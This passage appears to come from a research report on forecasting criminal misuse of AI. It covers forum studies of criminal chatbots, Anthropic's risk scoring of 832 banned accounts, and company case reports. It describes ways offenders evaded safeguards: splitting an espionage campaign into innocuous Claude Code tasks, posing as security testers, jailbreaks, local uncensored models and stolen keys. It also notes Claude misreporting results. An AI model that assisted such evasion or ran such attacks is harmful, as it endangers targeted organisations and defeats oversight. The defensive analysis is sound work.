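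The amount of discussion about a tool is a poor guide to how much people use it, because discussion can fall whether the tool fails or succeeds. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of criminal chatbots fell after early 2024, apparently because few people had found them useful. Discussion of automated article writing also fell, and they suggest this was because the methods had matured and people no longer needed advice.

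### The delay on Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues make the most direct claim about warning time. They ordered the nine Dread communities by stage of fraud, from acquiring tools and stolen card data to attacking banks and laundering the proceeds. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 682 (62%) were in /d/hacking.

Members of two communities first mentioned AI more than a year after ChatGPT's release. In /d/Banks, where people discuss attacks on banks, the first mention came in May 2024, 18 months after the release. In /d/Laundromat, the laundering community, it came in February 2025, after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues argue that new methods will appear in the hacking and fraud-technique communities long before they reach these two, and they offer the delays as a preliminary estimate of that lag.

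The concentration of AI mentions is probably real. At the rate seen in the fraud-technique communities, /d/Banks would have had about 11 mentions instead of 3, and /d/Laundromat about 19 instead of 5. But Dread divides its discussions by topic, so a launderer with a question about software may well ask it in /d/hacking. Even there, only about 1% of posts and comments mentioned AI.

The delays are much less reliable, because they depend on three mentions in one community and five in the other. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, the first would come after nine or ten months on average, and there would be about a one in seven chance that it took 18 months or more. Much of the delay in /d/Banks could therefore be due to the rarity of mentions alone.

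The same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 500 for the 27 months in /d/Laundromat, so launderers may really have started talking about AI late. But interest in AI probably grew over the period, which would also delay first mentions.

A few missed posts could change both dates. The published list of search expressions omits "AI" on its own and DeepSeek, a Chinese model that came up in 17 of the 61 threads on mainstream products in Dupont and colleagues' sample, second only to ChatGPT. The search would have missed, for example, a 2023 post in /d/Banks whose writer said he had asked "an AI" for help.

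The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. The earliest match in /d/hacking dates from April 2018, when some members were already discussing older forms of AI. The subject reached /d/Banks more than six years later, but nobody could have used the 2018 post as a warning. It is more sensible to count from ChatGPT's release, although defenders didn't need to read a forum to learn about ChatGPT.

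These delays also differ from lead times because they end with another post rather than a harm. Launderers may have been using ChatGPT since 2023 without mentioning it, or may hardly use it now. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the silence reflects little use, slow adoption or caution about what people write in a semi-public place.

They propose that future monitoring systems measure the time between early discussion of a technique and its later criminal use. To do that, researchers would have to follow one technique at a time. For example, they could record when somebody first explained how to pass a bank's identity check with a generated photograph, then look in bank or police records for the first fraud that used the method.

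### Chatbots for criminals

In June 2023, sellers began advertising WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, on several forums. According to Sophos, they ran a slick promotional campaign and said the product used GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model. WormGPT attracted heavy press coverage and closed in August. In a farewell post, the developer called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak. Some users alleged that the project had been a scam.

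Other sellers copied the idea. *Malla* (Lin, Cui et al., 2024) compared the services on sale in 2023. WormGPT cost €109 a month, FraudGPT €90 a month and Evil-GPT $10. All three sellers claimed their product could write malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, so an analyst could not have told the products apart by their advertised functions.

Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, tried to buy FraudGPT, whose advertised features included undetectable malware, scans for software flaws and checks of stolen card numbers. After long negotiations, the seller supplied a username and password that didn't work, then asked Talos to pay cryptocurrency for a "crack" of the login page. Talos concluded that he had no product, and other buyers confirmed that he had cheated them too. The features in such adverts are better evidence of what sellers think their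 customers want than of how criminals use language models, though Talos still treats them as evidence of use.

Counting mentions would be just as misleading. In 2025, Dupont and colleagues collected 50 threads about criminal AI products. WormGPT came up in 13 of them, though it had closed two years earlier, and FraudGPT came up in 9. One post advised readers to avoid both as scams, but counting it as a mention would have made both look more popular. Of the 27 products in the sample, 21 came up only once or twice.

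Press coverage also prompts some of the forum discussion. In January 2025, a user of the Russian forum XSS wrote that GhostGPT was all over the news but that he couldn't find it, and asked whether it existed. Much of the discussion of deepfake fraud that Hughes and colleagues read consisted of comments on news stories. A security firm's report about a criminal chatbot can therefore prompt many forum posts, which another firm may then count as growing criminal interest.

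Adverts for such tools may also be rarer than the coverage suggests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of language models without safety restrictions, began with 16,106 listings on three forums and, after filtering and a manual check, found only 32 about such models. About 20 promoted applications like WormGPT. In the others, experienced users explained how to set up an unrestricted model on one's own computer. These instructions are probably more worrying than the adverts, because they describe a method that works and that no AI company can monitor.

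Reports from 2026 describe a busier market, though several come from firms that sell protection against it:

- In June, a speaker from the security firm Halcyon described a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*.
- In August, Antipov (2026), in *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*, reported that AI attack tools were on sale by subscription for as little as $8.
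- In September, Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reported on Luciferus, a subscription chatbot that Sophos judged able to generate malware.
- In October, Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reported the security firm Bitsight's finding that talk about AI agents had risen by 67%. Bitsight had also found an autonomous hacking tool on sale, which ran on stolen access keys for AI services.
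- In December, CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) described sellers who pass off ordinary language models to novices as hacking software, usually for $20 to $50.

Luciferus and the stolen keys suggest that not all of the market is fraud. Open-weight models are much better now than when GPT-J was released, so a seller who only repackages one can offer something useful. The 67% rise in discussion is harder to interpret, because people may be talking about tools they have bought, complaining about them or repeating what they read in the news.

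In the interview, Dupont proposed tracking the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI, since sellers have no reason to hide a selling point. A rising share might show that offenders were moving from experiments to routine use. He added that "advertising does not mean adoption", and the history of FraudGPT supports him. Because AI helps sell products, sellers also have a strong incentive to claim it falsely. The measure would be more informative if analysts bought a sample of the products, as Talos tried to do, and reported how many worked.

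Hughes and colleagues suggest watching prices, because if a company's restrictions are effective, people will pay someone else to get around them. The price of a forbidden image therefore gives a rough idea of how hard it is to make. Unlike an advertised feature, a price that people pay is hard to fake. But the price could also fall because more sellers have entered the market, or because buyers have learned that the product is poor.

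### Who doesn't post

Forum data have a strong collection bias because some offenders and activities are much easier to observe than others. Hughes and colleagues say that their data don't cover closed groups or larger, more organised attackers. State hackers have little reason to discuss their work with strangers, and the espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 could have run its whole operation without posting on a forum.

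Some heavy users of AI are known to be missing from the forums. In its second survey, Sophos found only limited use of AI on the forums, but noted that Chinese-language groups running long investment scams often used it to generate text and images. Hughes and colleagues found mostly speculation about deepfakes in commercial fraud, while defenders had already seen offenders experimenting with them. An analyst relying only on the forums would have thought both kinds of misuse were still to come.

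Dupont and colleagues partly answer the objection that forum studies cover only amateurs. About 45% of their threads came from XSS and Exploit, two of the forums they class as elite, and they rated 32% of all conversations as technically advanced. They still found a great deal of doubt, which makes it less likely that Hughes and colleagues saw little disruption merely because they were reading beginners' posts.

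Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that people with a valuable method may keep it to themselves on any forum. They also warn that an unknown number of posts come from undercover analysts, who have to contribute regularly to keep their cover. Secrecy makes misuse look rarer than it is, while boasting, advertising and undercover posts make it look more common. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so researchers can't correct for them.

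Hughes and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that they missed successful users. When a criminal method works, they argue, others soon sell tools, guides and services based on it, and these would appear on the forums even if the inventor said nothing. They found hardly any such market for AI-based hacking tools. Offenders who had gained from AI would also have had a strong incentive to advertise it, because the subject was so fashionable.

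The argument is convincing for methods that a seller can package, but weaker when the useful product is an ordinary AI subscription. Hughes and colleagues report that when people asked for certain AI-driven bots, others told them to use the mainstream companies' own agents, which could already do much of the job. Nobody needed a market for such bots, so none developed. In the 2026 data, they did see strong demand for "skills", which are ready-made add-ons for AI systems. This looks like the start of the kind of market whose absence they had relied on. They still found no evidence of major disruption to hacking by July 2026.

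Offenders' caution about AI companies may make future misuse harder to see. Users in Dupont and colleagues' sample widely believed that OpenAI and Anthropic help the police, and they advised each other to strip identifying details from their prompts. Some recommended running DeepSeek on a private machine, though others replied that a home computer could never match the commercial models. If open-weight models keep improving, that objection will weaken, and more of the careful offenders will move to private machines, where the companies can't log their prompts. Forums are a natural place to look for this kind of warning because offenders discuss their beliefs and complaints there.

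Private channels are another gap in the evidence. All 163 conversations in the study came from forums, although Flare also collects messages from more than 87,000 Telegram channels. Hughes and colleagues concede that some communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube, but they expect that any real breakthrough would spread back to the forums.

To draw information back into the open, Bossi and colleagues built DarkBot, a set of AI agents that pose as an ordinary forum user and question people in a thread. In a trial with 20 matched pairs of threads, those assigned to DarkBot gained an average of 3.85 more pieces of threat intelligence over a week than their matches. Across 104 live conversations, people told it about ongoing data breaches and about newly published attack techniques they were already trying, and no forum banned it.

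Part of the gain may have come simply from keeping the threads active. Even so, asking someone what he is testing now is more likely to produce an early warning than searching for words he has already written. His answer may be a boast, and DarkBot can't check it. If many security firms adopted the method, their own bots would also produce a growing share of the talk about AI on criminal forums.

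## Whether offender profiles predict dangerous use

Another way to anticipate misuse is to study the people likely to commit it. Analysts profile a person or group by identity, skill, motive, tools and past techniques, and infer what they will do next. The defenders at Lockheed Martin relied on a simple profile in 2009 when they expected the same group to reuse its backdoor. A MITRE diagram compares the techniques of APT28 with those of another hacking group, APT29, and marks the ones both have used. A defender worried about both groups could start with the shared techniques.

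Profiles can also describe types of offender. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) considered actor profiles together with the phases of an attack to judge whether generative AI would help hackers. A company planning a release could use the same approach and conclude that a novice would need a model's help with nearly everything, while a state's programmers would mostly use it to save time.

Offender profiles can predict dangerous use only if the traits in them are related to the harm people go on to cause. That is a fair assumption for APT28, which has a long public record, but a less safe one for a chatbot account with a false name and a two-week history. For such an account, the analyst has little evidence beyond the requests themselves, and a competent request no longer shows that the user is skilled, because a model may have written it.

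### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether offender profiles work for AI misuse. This Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned over a year. It excludes banned accounts that lacked enough detail to work out the user's techniques.

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarized what each user did, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics and 482 different techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

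Most of the users wanted help preparing for an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, 65% to disguise malicious code and 55% to disable or get around security tools. Far fewer used it once inside a victim's network. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers on the network.

Because the techniques come from summaries, the number recorded for an account depends partly on how much the investigators found out about it. If they looked harder at the accounts that worried them most, the extra scrutiny alone would raise those accounts' totals.

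### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is the sum of three components:

- **Threat (0–35 points)** covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled the user seems, any threat intelligence about the account and any attempts to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill from the user's prompts and use of tools.
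- **Vulnerability (0–35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm and how the user reached it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the API, which lets other software call the model, earn the most points because they make it easier to automate actions.
- **Impact (0–30 points)** combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences.

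Suppose a user tells Claude Code that he has broken into a company's network and wants to copy employees' passwords. He seems moderately skilled and has opened a new account to get around a ban. Nobody has reported a theft. This example and its points are invented, but the components and their ranges are Anthropic's.

| Component | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Stated intent, moderate skill, an attempt to evade a ban, no link to a known group | 20 of 35 |
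| Vulnerability | A model able to do most of the work, used through Claude Code | 25 of 35 |
| Impact | Requests that the classifiers rate as harmful, but no known victim | 6 of 30 |
| Total | | 51 of 100 |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact instead of adding them. If the analyst divided each component's score by its maximum and multiplied the results, the same account would score 20/35 × 25/35 × 6/30, or about 8 out of 100. If the account had no points for impact, multiplying would give 0, while adding would still give 45.

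Guru and colleagues chose to add the components so that a case would stay visible when one was missing or unclear. In one of their examples, an offender has built working malware with Claude but, as far as anyone knows, hasn't used it. In another, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, but a company would still want to know about the exploit.

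This makes sense for deciding which cases deserve attention. But the score can change when investigators learn something new, even if the user does nothing more. If the company in the invented example later reported stolen files, the points for impact might rise to 24 and the total to 69. An account may therefore look more dangerous than another only because its victim reported the harm.

### Skill, techniques and access

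Security teams often treat attackers as more dangerous if they are skilled and use a wide range of techniques. Guru and colleagues tested this using correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly. Skill was part of the score, so they removed it and compared skill with the rest of the score, finding a correlation of 0.28. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27.

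Both relationships are weak. With a correlation of 0.28, an analyst who picked two accounts at random and guessed that the more skilled user had the higher remaining score would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

The number of techniques also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a mature, well-resourced operation.

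Users who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding agents also had statistically indistinguishable scores. This is odd, because the score gives extra points for using the API and for using Claude Code. The extra points may be few, or the chat users may have made more harmful requests. Despite the size of the study, the comparison could also easily miss a modest difference, because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code and only about 166 didn't.

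Using AI inside a victim's network did distinguish the high-scoring accounts. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Copying stored passwords from a compromised computer and planting web shells, which give an intruder remote control of a web server, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as in the whole group. Phishing messages aimed at particular people were about equally common at both ends of the scale.

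So an analyst who wants to know which banned accounts would worry Anthropic most should ask what the users were doing, rather than how skilled they seemed. The number of techniques would have been especially misleading for the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which scored 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

### What the score can predict

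Guru and colleagues state that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The correlations therefore show that skill is a poor guide to Anthropic's level of concern, but not that it is a poor guide to harm. A skilled intruder and a beginner could make the same requests and get similar scores, even though the skilled one might be far more likely to succeed.

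The scoring method may also explain some of the link between lateral movement and high scores. Guru and colleagues say they give lateral movement, password copying and web shells the highest risk weight. Even without such a weight, someone already inside a network would usually get more points for impact than someone still writing malware. The researchers removed skill from the score before comparing the two, but they don't report a similar check for lateral movement.

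Lateral movement is also too rare to explain much of the variation in scores across all accounts. The 54 accounts that used AI for it scored 10.5 points higher on average than the rest, a gap too large to put down to chance. But with so few accounts, lateral movement correlates with the score more strongly than the number of techniques does (0.27) only if the scores' standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is below about 10 points. If it is higher, the "strongest marker" explains less of the variation than the number of techniques, which Guru and colleagues call a weak predictor. The marker is useful for picking out a few worrying accounts, but it doesn't help rank the other 778.

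A request for help moving through a network also comes late, because the break-in has already happened. Banning the account may still stop data theft or a ransomware attack, so the request can give some lead time for those harms, but none for the intrusion. A request to develop malware often comes earlier, but two-thirds of the accounts made one, so it does little to distinguish the dangerous users from the rest.

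To test whether a profile predicts dangerous use, researchers would have to score accounts using only their early activity and then check what the users did later. Suppose a user asks for a password stealer on Monday and for help using the stolen passwords on Thursday. If a profile based on what the company knew on Monday had marked the user as unusually likely to go further, it would have given three days' warning. Anthropic could run this test on its own logs, at least for accounts that stayed active for more than a few days. The published study compares accounts with one another and one half of the year with the other, but it doesn't follow individual users over time.

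Such a test would also be incomplete, because the company can't see what banned users would have done next if it hadn't banned them.

### Offenders missing from the study

Skill may be more strongly correlated with dangerous use among all offenders than among banned accounts, where the correlation is 0.28. If a company notices only users who are obviously skilled or ask for something obviously harmful, it will miss unskilled users with minor requests. The unskilled users it does catch will mostly be those with harmful requests, so in its records they will look about as dangerous as the skilled ones. Claude's grades for skill must also contain some errors, which would tend to weaken the measured correlation further.

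Skilled offenders may also be missing from the data because they use other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, as some forum users recommended. For this reason, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

Verizon's annual report on data breaches reanalyzed the first 11 months of the same Anthropic data, so it is not an independent check on Anthropic's findings. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Verizon found a median of 15 techniques per offender and concluded that "AI’s primary impact is currently operational", meaning that offenders mainly used it to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. theCUBE Research reports that fewer than 2.5% of the observations in Verizon's analysis involved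 less common techniques with few earlier examples of malware. This agrees with the AI companies' abuse reports, in which offenders mostly used models for familiar work.

The study's most important gap is that it includes only banned accounts, so it can't show how many legitimate users share the traits of a high-risk offender. Security staff, for example, may ask a model for help with lateral movement, password copying and web shells when they test their own employers' networks. The study helps rank people whom Anthropic has already decided to ban, which is much easier than finding them.

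### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, and they argue that this didn't require the users to become more skilled.

Users' requests offer some support for this. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts on a system or network, rose by 8.9%, and automated removal of stolen data by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of attack tools by 12%. The researchers also saw more users of low and moderate skill taking part in live operations.

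But these changes are small compared with the rise in the scores. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year, and Guru and colleagues write that the top techniques and their frequency didn't change much. Something else probably contributed to the rise, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have.

Better detection alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose there are always 1,000 low-risk offenders and 1,000 of medium risk or above. At first the company catches 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the higher-risk group, or 200 and 100 accounts, so 33% of its cases are medium risk or above. It then gets better at detecting live attacks and catches 25% of the higher-risk group. It now has 250 accounts from that group and still 200 low-risk accounts, so the share rises to 56% even though the offenders haven't changed.

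The score could also have risen because the model improved. A more capable model can enable more harm, so the same request can score higher on vulnerability. The increase in danger would be real, but it would come from a change in Claude rather than in the people misusing it, and a forecaster could have expected it from tests of the new model.

The cut-off may make the rise look larger than it is. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share from 33% to 56%. Many accounts would then have moved from just below the cut-off to just above it.

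Guru and colleagues also report that more people are using AI for cyber operations. That is likely, but a sample of accounts selected for their detail is poor evidence of it.

### What ATT&CK left out

Guru and colleagues could match all 13,873 observations to ATT&CK, but version 18 had no entries for what they consider most dangerous, such as a model that links the stages of an attack, decides what to do next as circumstances change, and acts without waiting for a person.

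Comparing intruders by their ATT&CK techniques misses differences in speed and scale, which are most of what AI has added. Suppose two intruders have the same list of techniques because both scan a network, steal a password, log in to a second computer, compress its files and send them out. One asks a chatbot for each command, types it in by hand and takes three weeks. The other uses an agent that does everything in an hour and repeats it at 40 companies overnight.

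The individual steps in the attack are old and only the way it combines them is new, which helps explain why the same data can look alarming to Anthropic and fairly familiar to Verizon.

Guru and colleagues expect agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps, to become the best way to tell which users are dangerous. They reason that as more offenders use AI inside victims' networks, doing so will no longer set the dangerous ones apart. The argument is sensible, but the study's detailed evidence for it comes from a single espionage campaign. It would be more convincing if the researchers had graded the scaffolding of all 832 accounts and compared those grades with the scores. They are developing ways to detect multi-step autonomous activity, which may make that comparison possible.

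MITRE has changed the catalogue since the study. In April it split defence evasion, the study's largest category, into two tactics called stealth and defence impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Researchers who repeat the study with a newer version will have to convert the old figures before comparing them with the new ones.

In October, MITRE added techniques that target or use AI, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees) lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new techniques. In these attacks, someone feeds a model instructions that make it misbehave, rather than using a model to run the attack. An existing MITRE entry, *Query Public AI Services*, covers attackers who use AI services to research their targets.

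New entries for orchestration would let analysts in different organisations record it the same way and count how often it happens. The entries would still need to indicate how much a person was involved, because otherwise an agent that asks for approval at every step would get the same label as one that runs all night unattended.

### A hundred offenders among ten million users

Even a very accurate profile would produce mostly false alarms if a company applied it to all its users, because offenders are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 100 of whom are malicious, and a profile flags 99% of the malicious users and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones.

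Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million users are offenders, and a profile flags 99 of them along with 0.1% of the legitimate users, or about 10,000 people. The profile's recall would be 99%, but its precision would be 99 / (99 + 10,000), or about 1%. If checking each flag took 20 minutes, the company would need roughly two full-time analysts for a year to find the 99 offenders.

| Malicious users out of 10 million | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
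|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, or offenders would have to be a hundred times as common. No real profile is likely to come close to these rates. Lateral movement, the best single marker in Anthropic's study, would have found only 54 of the 832 banned accounts.

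The number of offenders is also hard to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change various parts of a cyber risk. Their estimates varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers and how often each one tries. A company that used profiles to forecast misuse before a release would need these numbers.

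A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 offenders and 10 legitimate users would remain flagged, and precision would rise to about 91%. In practice the mistakes would overlap. If both checks rely on users' requests, a security tester wrongly flagged by the first will probably be flagged by the second too. Mishcon de Reya reports from its own testing that legitimate security professionals set off the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model during routine work.

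Information from outside the conversation is more useful here. Anthropic sends riskier dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets network defenders keep using its models. If the programme reliably recognises security staff, it rules out many of the people most likely to be mistaken for offenders. But an offender who could pass as security staff would be harder to catch.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to a flag. Banning 10,000 innocent people to stop 99 offenders would be hard to defend. Fable passes suspicious cyber requests to a less capable model, which is a nuisance for legitimate users but far less serious than a ban. A company that responds this mildly can act on fairly weak evidence and keep its investigators for users whose later requests provide more evidence.

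## AI companies' case reports and the delay before detection

A person who never posts on a forum may still describe his plans to a chatbot to get help with them. AI companies can read many of those conversations, and they publish accounts of the worst misuse they find. OpenAI has done so since February 2024 and Anthropic since March 2025. These case reports are the most direct evidence of what offenders do with language models. But they describe misuse after the company has acted, and few give enough dates to show how long the misuse had gone on by then.

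### From logs to a case report

Anthropic's investigations have begun with leads from inside and outside the company. For its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), analysts found two intruders through their own searches of Claude activity. An automated tool for analysing conversations detected a Russian-speaking malware developer, and an independent researcher told the company about a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. For its September 2026 report, Anthropic also received tips from OpenAI about a political operator in Kenya and from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic.

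Analysts then read what the user asked and what the model answered, look for other accounts run by the same people, and search public sources for the results. In one case they tied about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account because the sites used the same hosting. They traced the account to a French advertising agency.

Offenders tell a chatbot things that an outside analyst would rarely learn. A group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scammers in Cambodia who used ChatGPT to write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert campaigns against the government's critics.

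The same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but his later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. His request still revealed the plan. A refused request is one of the few pieces of evidence that can come before an operation starts, and it could serve as a warning if an analyst sees it in time.

An AI company usually can't see what a user does with an answer outside its product. OpenAI estimated the Cambodian scammers' income mainly from what they typed into ChatGPT, and it couldn't check whether they were exaggerating. Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. This suggests someone was already using the malware, but it doesn't identify a victim.

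Some activity is hard to detect even while it is happening. A platform that gave virologists access to Claude used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Offenders who steal a customer's access key look like that customer.

### How long the misuse lasted

The table gives the dates of the main cases, with "not stated" where the company gave no date. OpenAI reported the cases of the Korean-language developers and the Cambodian dating scam, and Anthropic reported the rest. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, which gives a rough range for undated closures.

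| Case | Misuse began | What exposed it | Accounts closed | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware campaign | Accounts opened 22 October 2024 | Internet addresses and domains already known | Two of four at once; the group abandoned the others | None through Claude |
| Lone extortionist | Not stated | Analysts' search, June 2025 | Not stated | At least 17 organisations in a month |
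| Intrusions in Vietnam | Not stated; lasted nine months | Analysts' search, date not stated | Not stated | Apparent breaches of telecoms firms and government databases |
| Ransomware seller | On forums by January 2025; first use of Claude not stated | Not stated | By August 2025 | Ransomware on sale; victims not stated |
| Chinese espionage campaign | Not stated | Sustained activity, mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | A handful of about 30 targets breached |
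| Korean-language malware developers | Not stated | Not stated | By October 2025 | Not stated |
| Cambodian dating scam | Not stated | Not stated | By February 2026 | Probably hundreds of victims a month |
| French fake news network | Mid-2025 | Research into influence campaigns in the region | December 2025 or later | At least 8,913 articles, few readers |
| Lone hacktivist | Spring 2026 | Not stated | By August 2026 | Access to at least 14 organisations |
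| Dating apps with AI personas | Not stated; observed in April 2026 | Not stated | By August 2026 | At least 25,000 people deceived |
| Russian drone swarm software | Mid-May 2026 | Internal investigation | By August 2026 | None reported |
| Chikungunya virus research | Not stated | Blocked request, May 2026 | May 2026 | None known |

No report gives both a start date and a closing date for a break-in, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the delay. The reports give some minimum figures. The intruder in Vietnam was active for nine months, and the hacktivist ran his campaign for a month on stolen access keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, used one stolen key for about three weeks.

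Bans that came too late for the first victims could still protect later ones. The extortionist hit at least 17 organisations in a month, so if the attacks were evenly spaced, a ban one week earlier would have spared about four of them. Preventing a particular break-in requires much faster action. One of the ShinyHunters intrusions went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

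AI companies have more time to detect offenders who need a long time to prepare. Anthropic closed the French network before the network had found an audience, and it banned a surveillance vendor's account in June 2026 while the vendor's platform was still a pilot. But journalists had already described that vendor's methods in 2023. Elections impose a fixed deadline. A former editor at the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova, who produced articles with Claude, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Anthropic removed his account no earlier than that December. It acted earlier in Kenya, removing an operator who was writing posts about an election due in 2027.

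In all but one of these cases, the offenders used the model before the company acted. The exception was in October 2024, when Anthropic banned North Korean accounts before they had sent a prompt, because they used addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had linked to earlier attacks. The hackers carried on without Claude, and outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims.

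A ban may not end the misuse either. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that a Russian propaganda operation the company had exposed in October 2024 was using its models again a year later. The operator of the virologists' platform regained access to Claude within days.

OpenAI's accounts have even fewer dates. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Several overlapped with groups that security firms had also described. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In August 2025, the FBI warned the public about fake law firms that target fraud victims, six months before OpenAI published its own account of such a scam. The date of OpenAI's ban is not available, so it is impossible to say whether OpenAI or the FBI noticed this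 kind of scam first.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's fullest account of a single case is its report on the Chinese espionage campaign. The operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked like ordinary technical work. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing clients' defences.

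An attack went roughly as follows:

1. An operator entered a target, and Claude mapped its network, often while doing the same to several others.
2. Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit one and tested it. In Anthropic's example, this took Claude one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.
3. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and certificates and worked out which systems each would open.
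4. It searched databases, copied records and sorted them by their value to an intelligence service. The example here took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.
5. It wrote up everything it had done, so that another operator could resume the attack. The group appears to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, mainly to approve the next stage. The tools were mostly free programs that security testers already use, but the framework that joined them together was new. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, which slowed the group down because the operators had to check its results.

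Sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection could have been days or months.

Anthropic published the case on 13 November, two months after detecting it. The report was the first usable warning for anyone the company hadn't told privately. A day later, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The first figure was hundreds of times too high, but nobody outside the company had the logs to check it.

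### Whether other offenders adopted the method

In its November report, Anthropic predicted that these techniques would spread and said that less experienced and poorer groups could now attempt such attacks. In September 2026, it wrote that this way of operating had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". This is the best available test of whether one detected case is a sign of others to come, because Anthropic published its prediction and then reported what it found over the following months.

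The September report describes six cyber cases, and five of them fit the prediction at least in part:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and automated most of its work, including rebuilding malware that security products had detected.
- ShinyHunters affiliates used AI agents to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.
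- A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, which included two undergraduates, had a lead agent divide work among many others and targeted about 50 organisations.
- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.
- The French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations.

In the sixth case, a group sold fake access to Claude and stole its customers' login details. Anthropic doesn't describe it running autonomous attacks.

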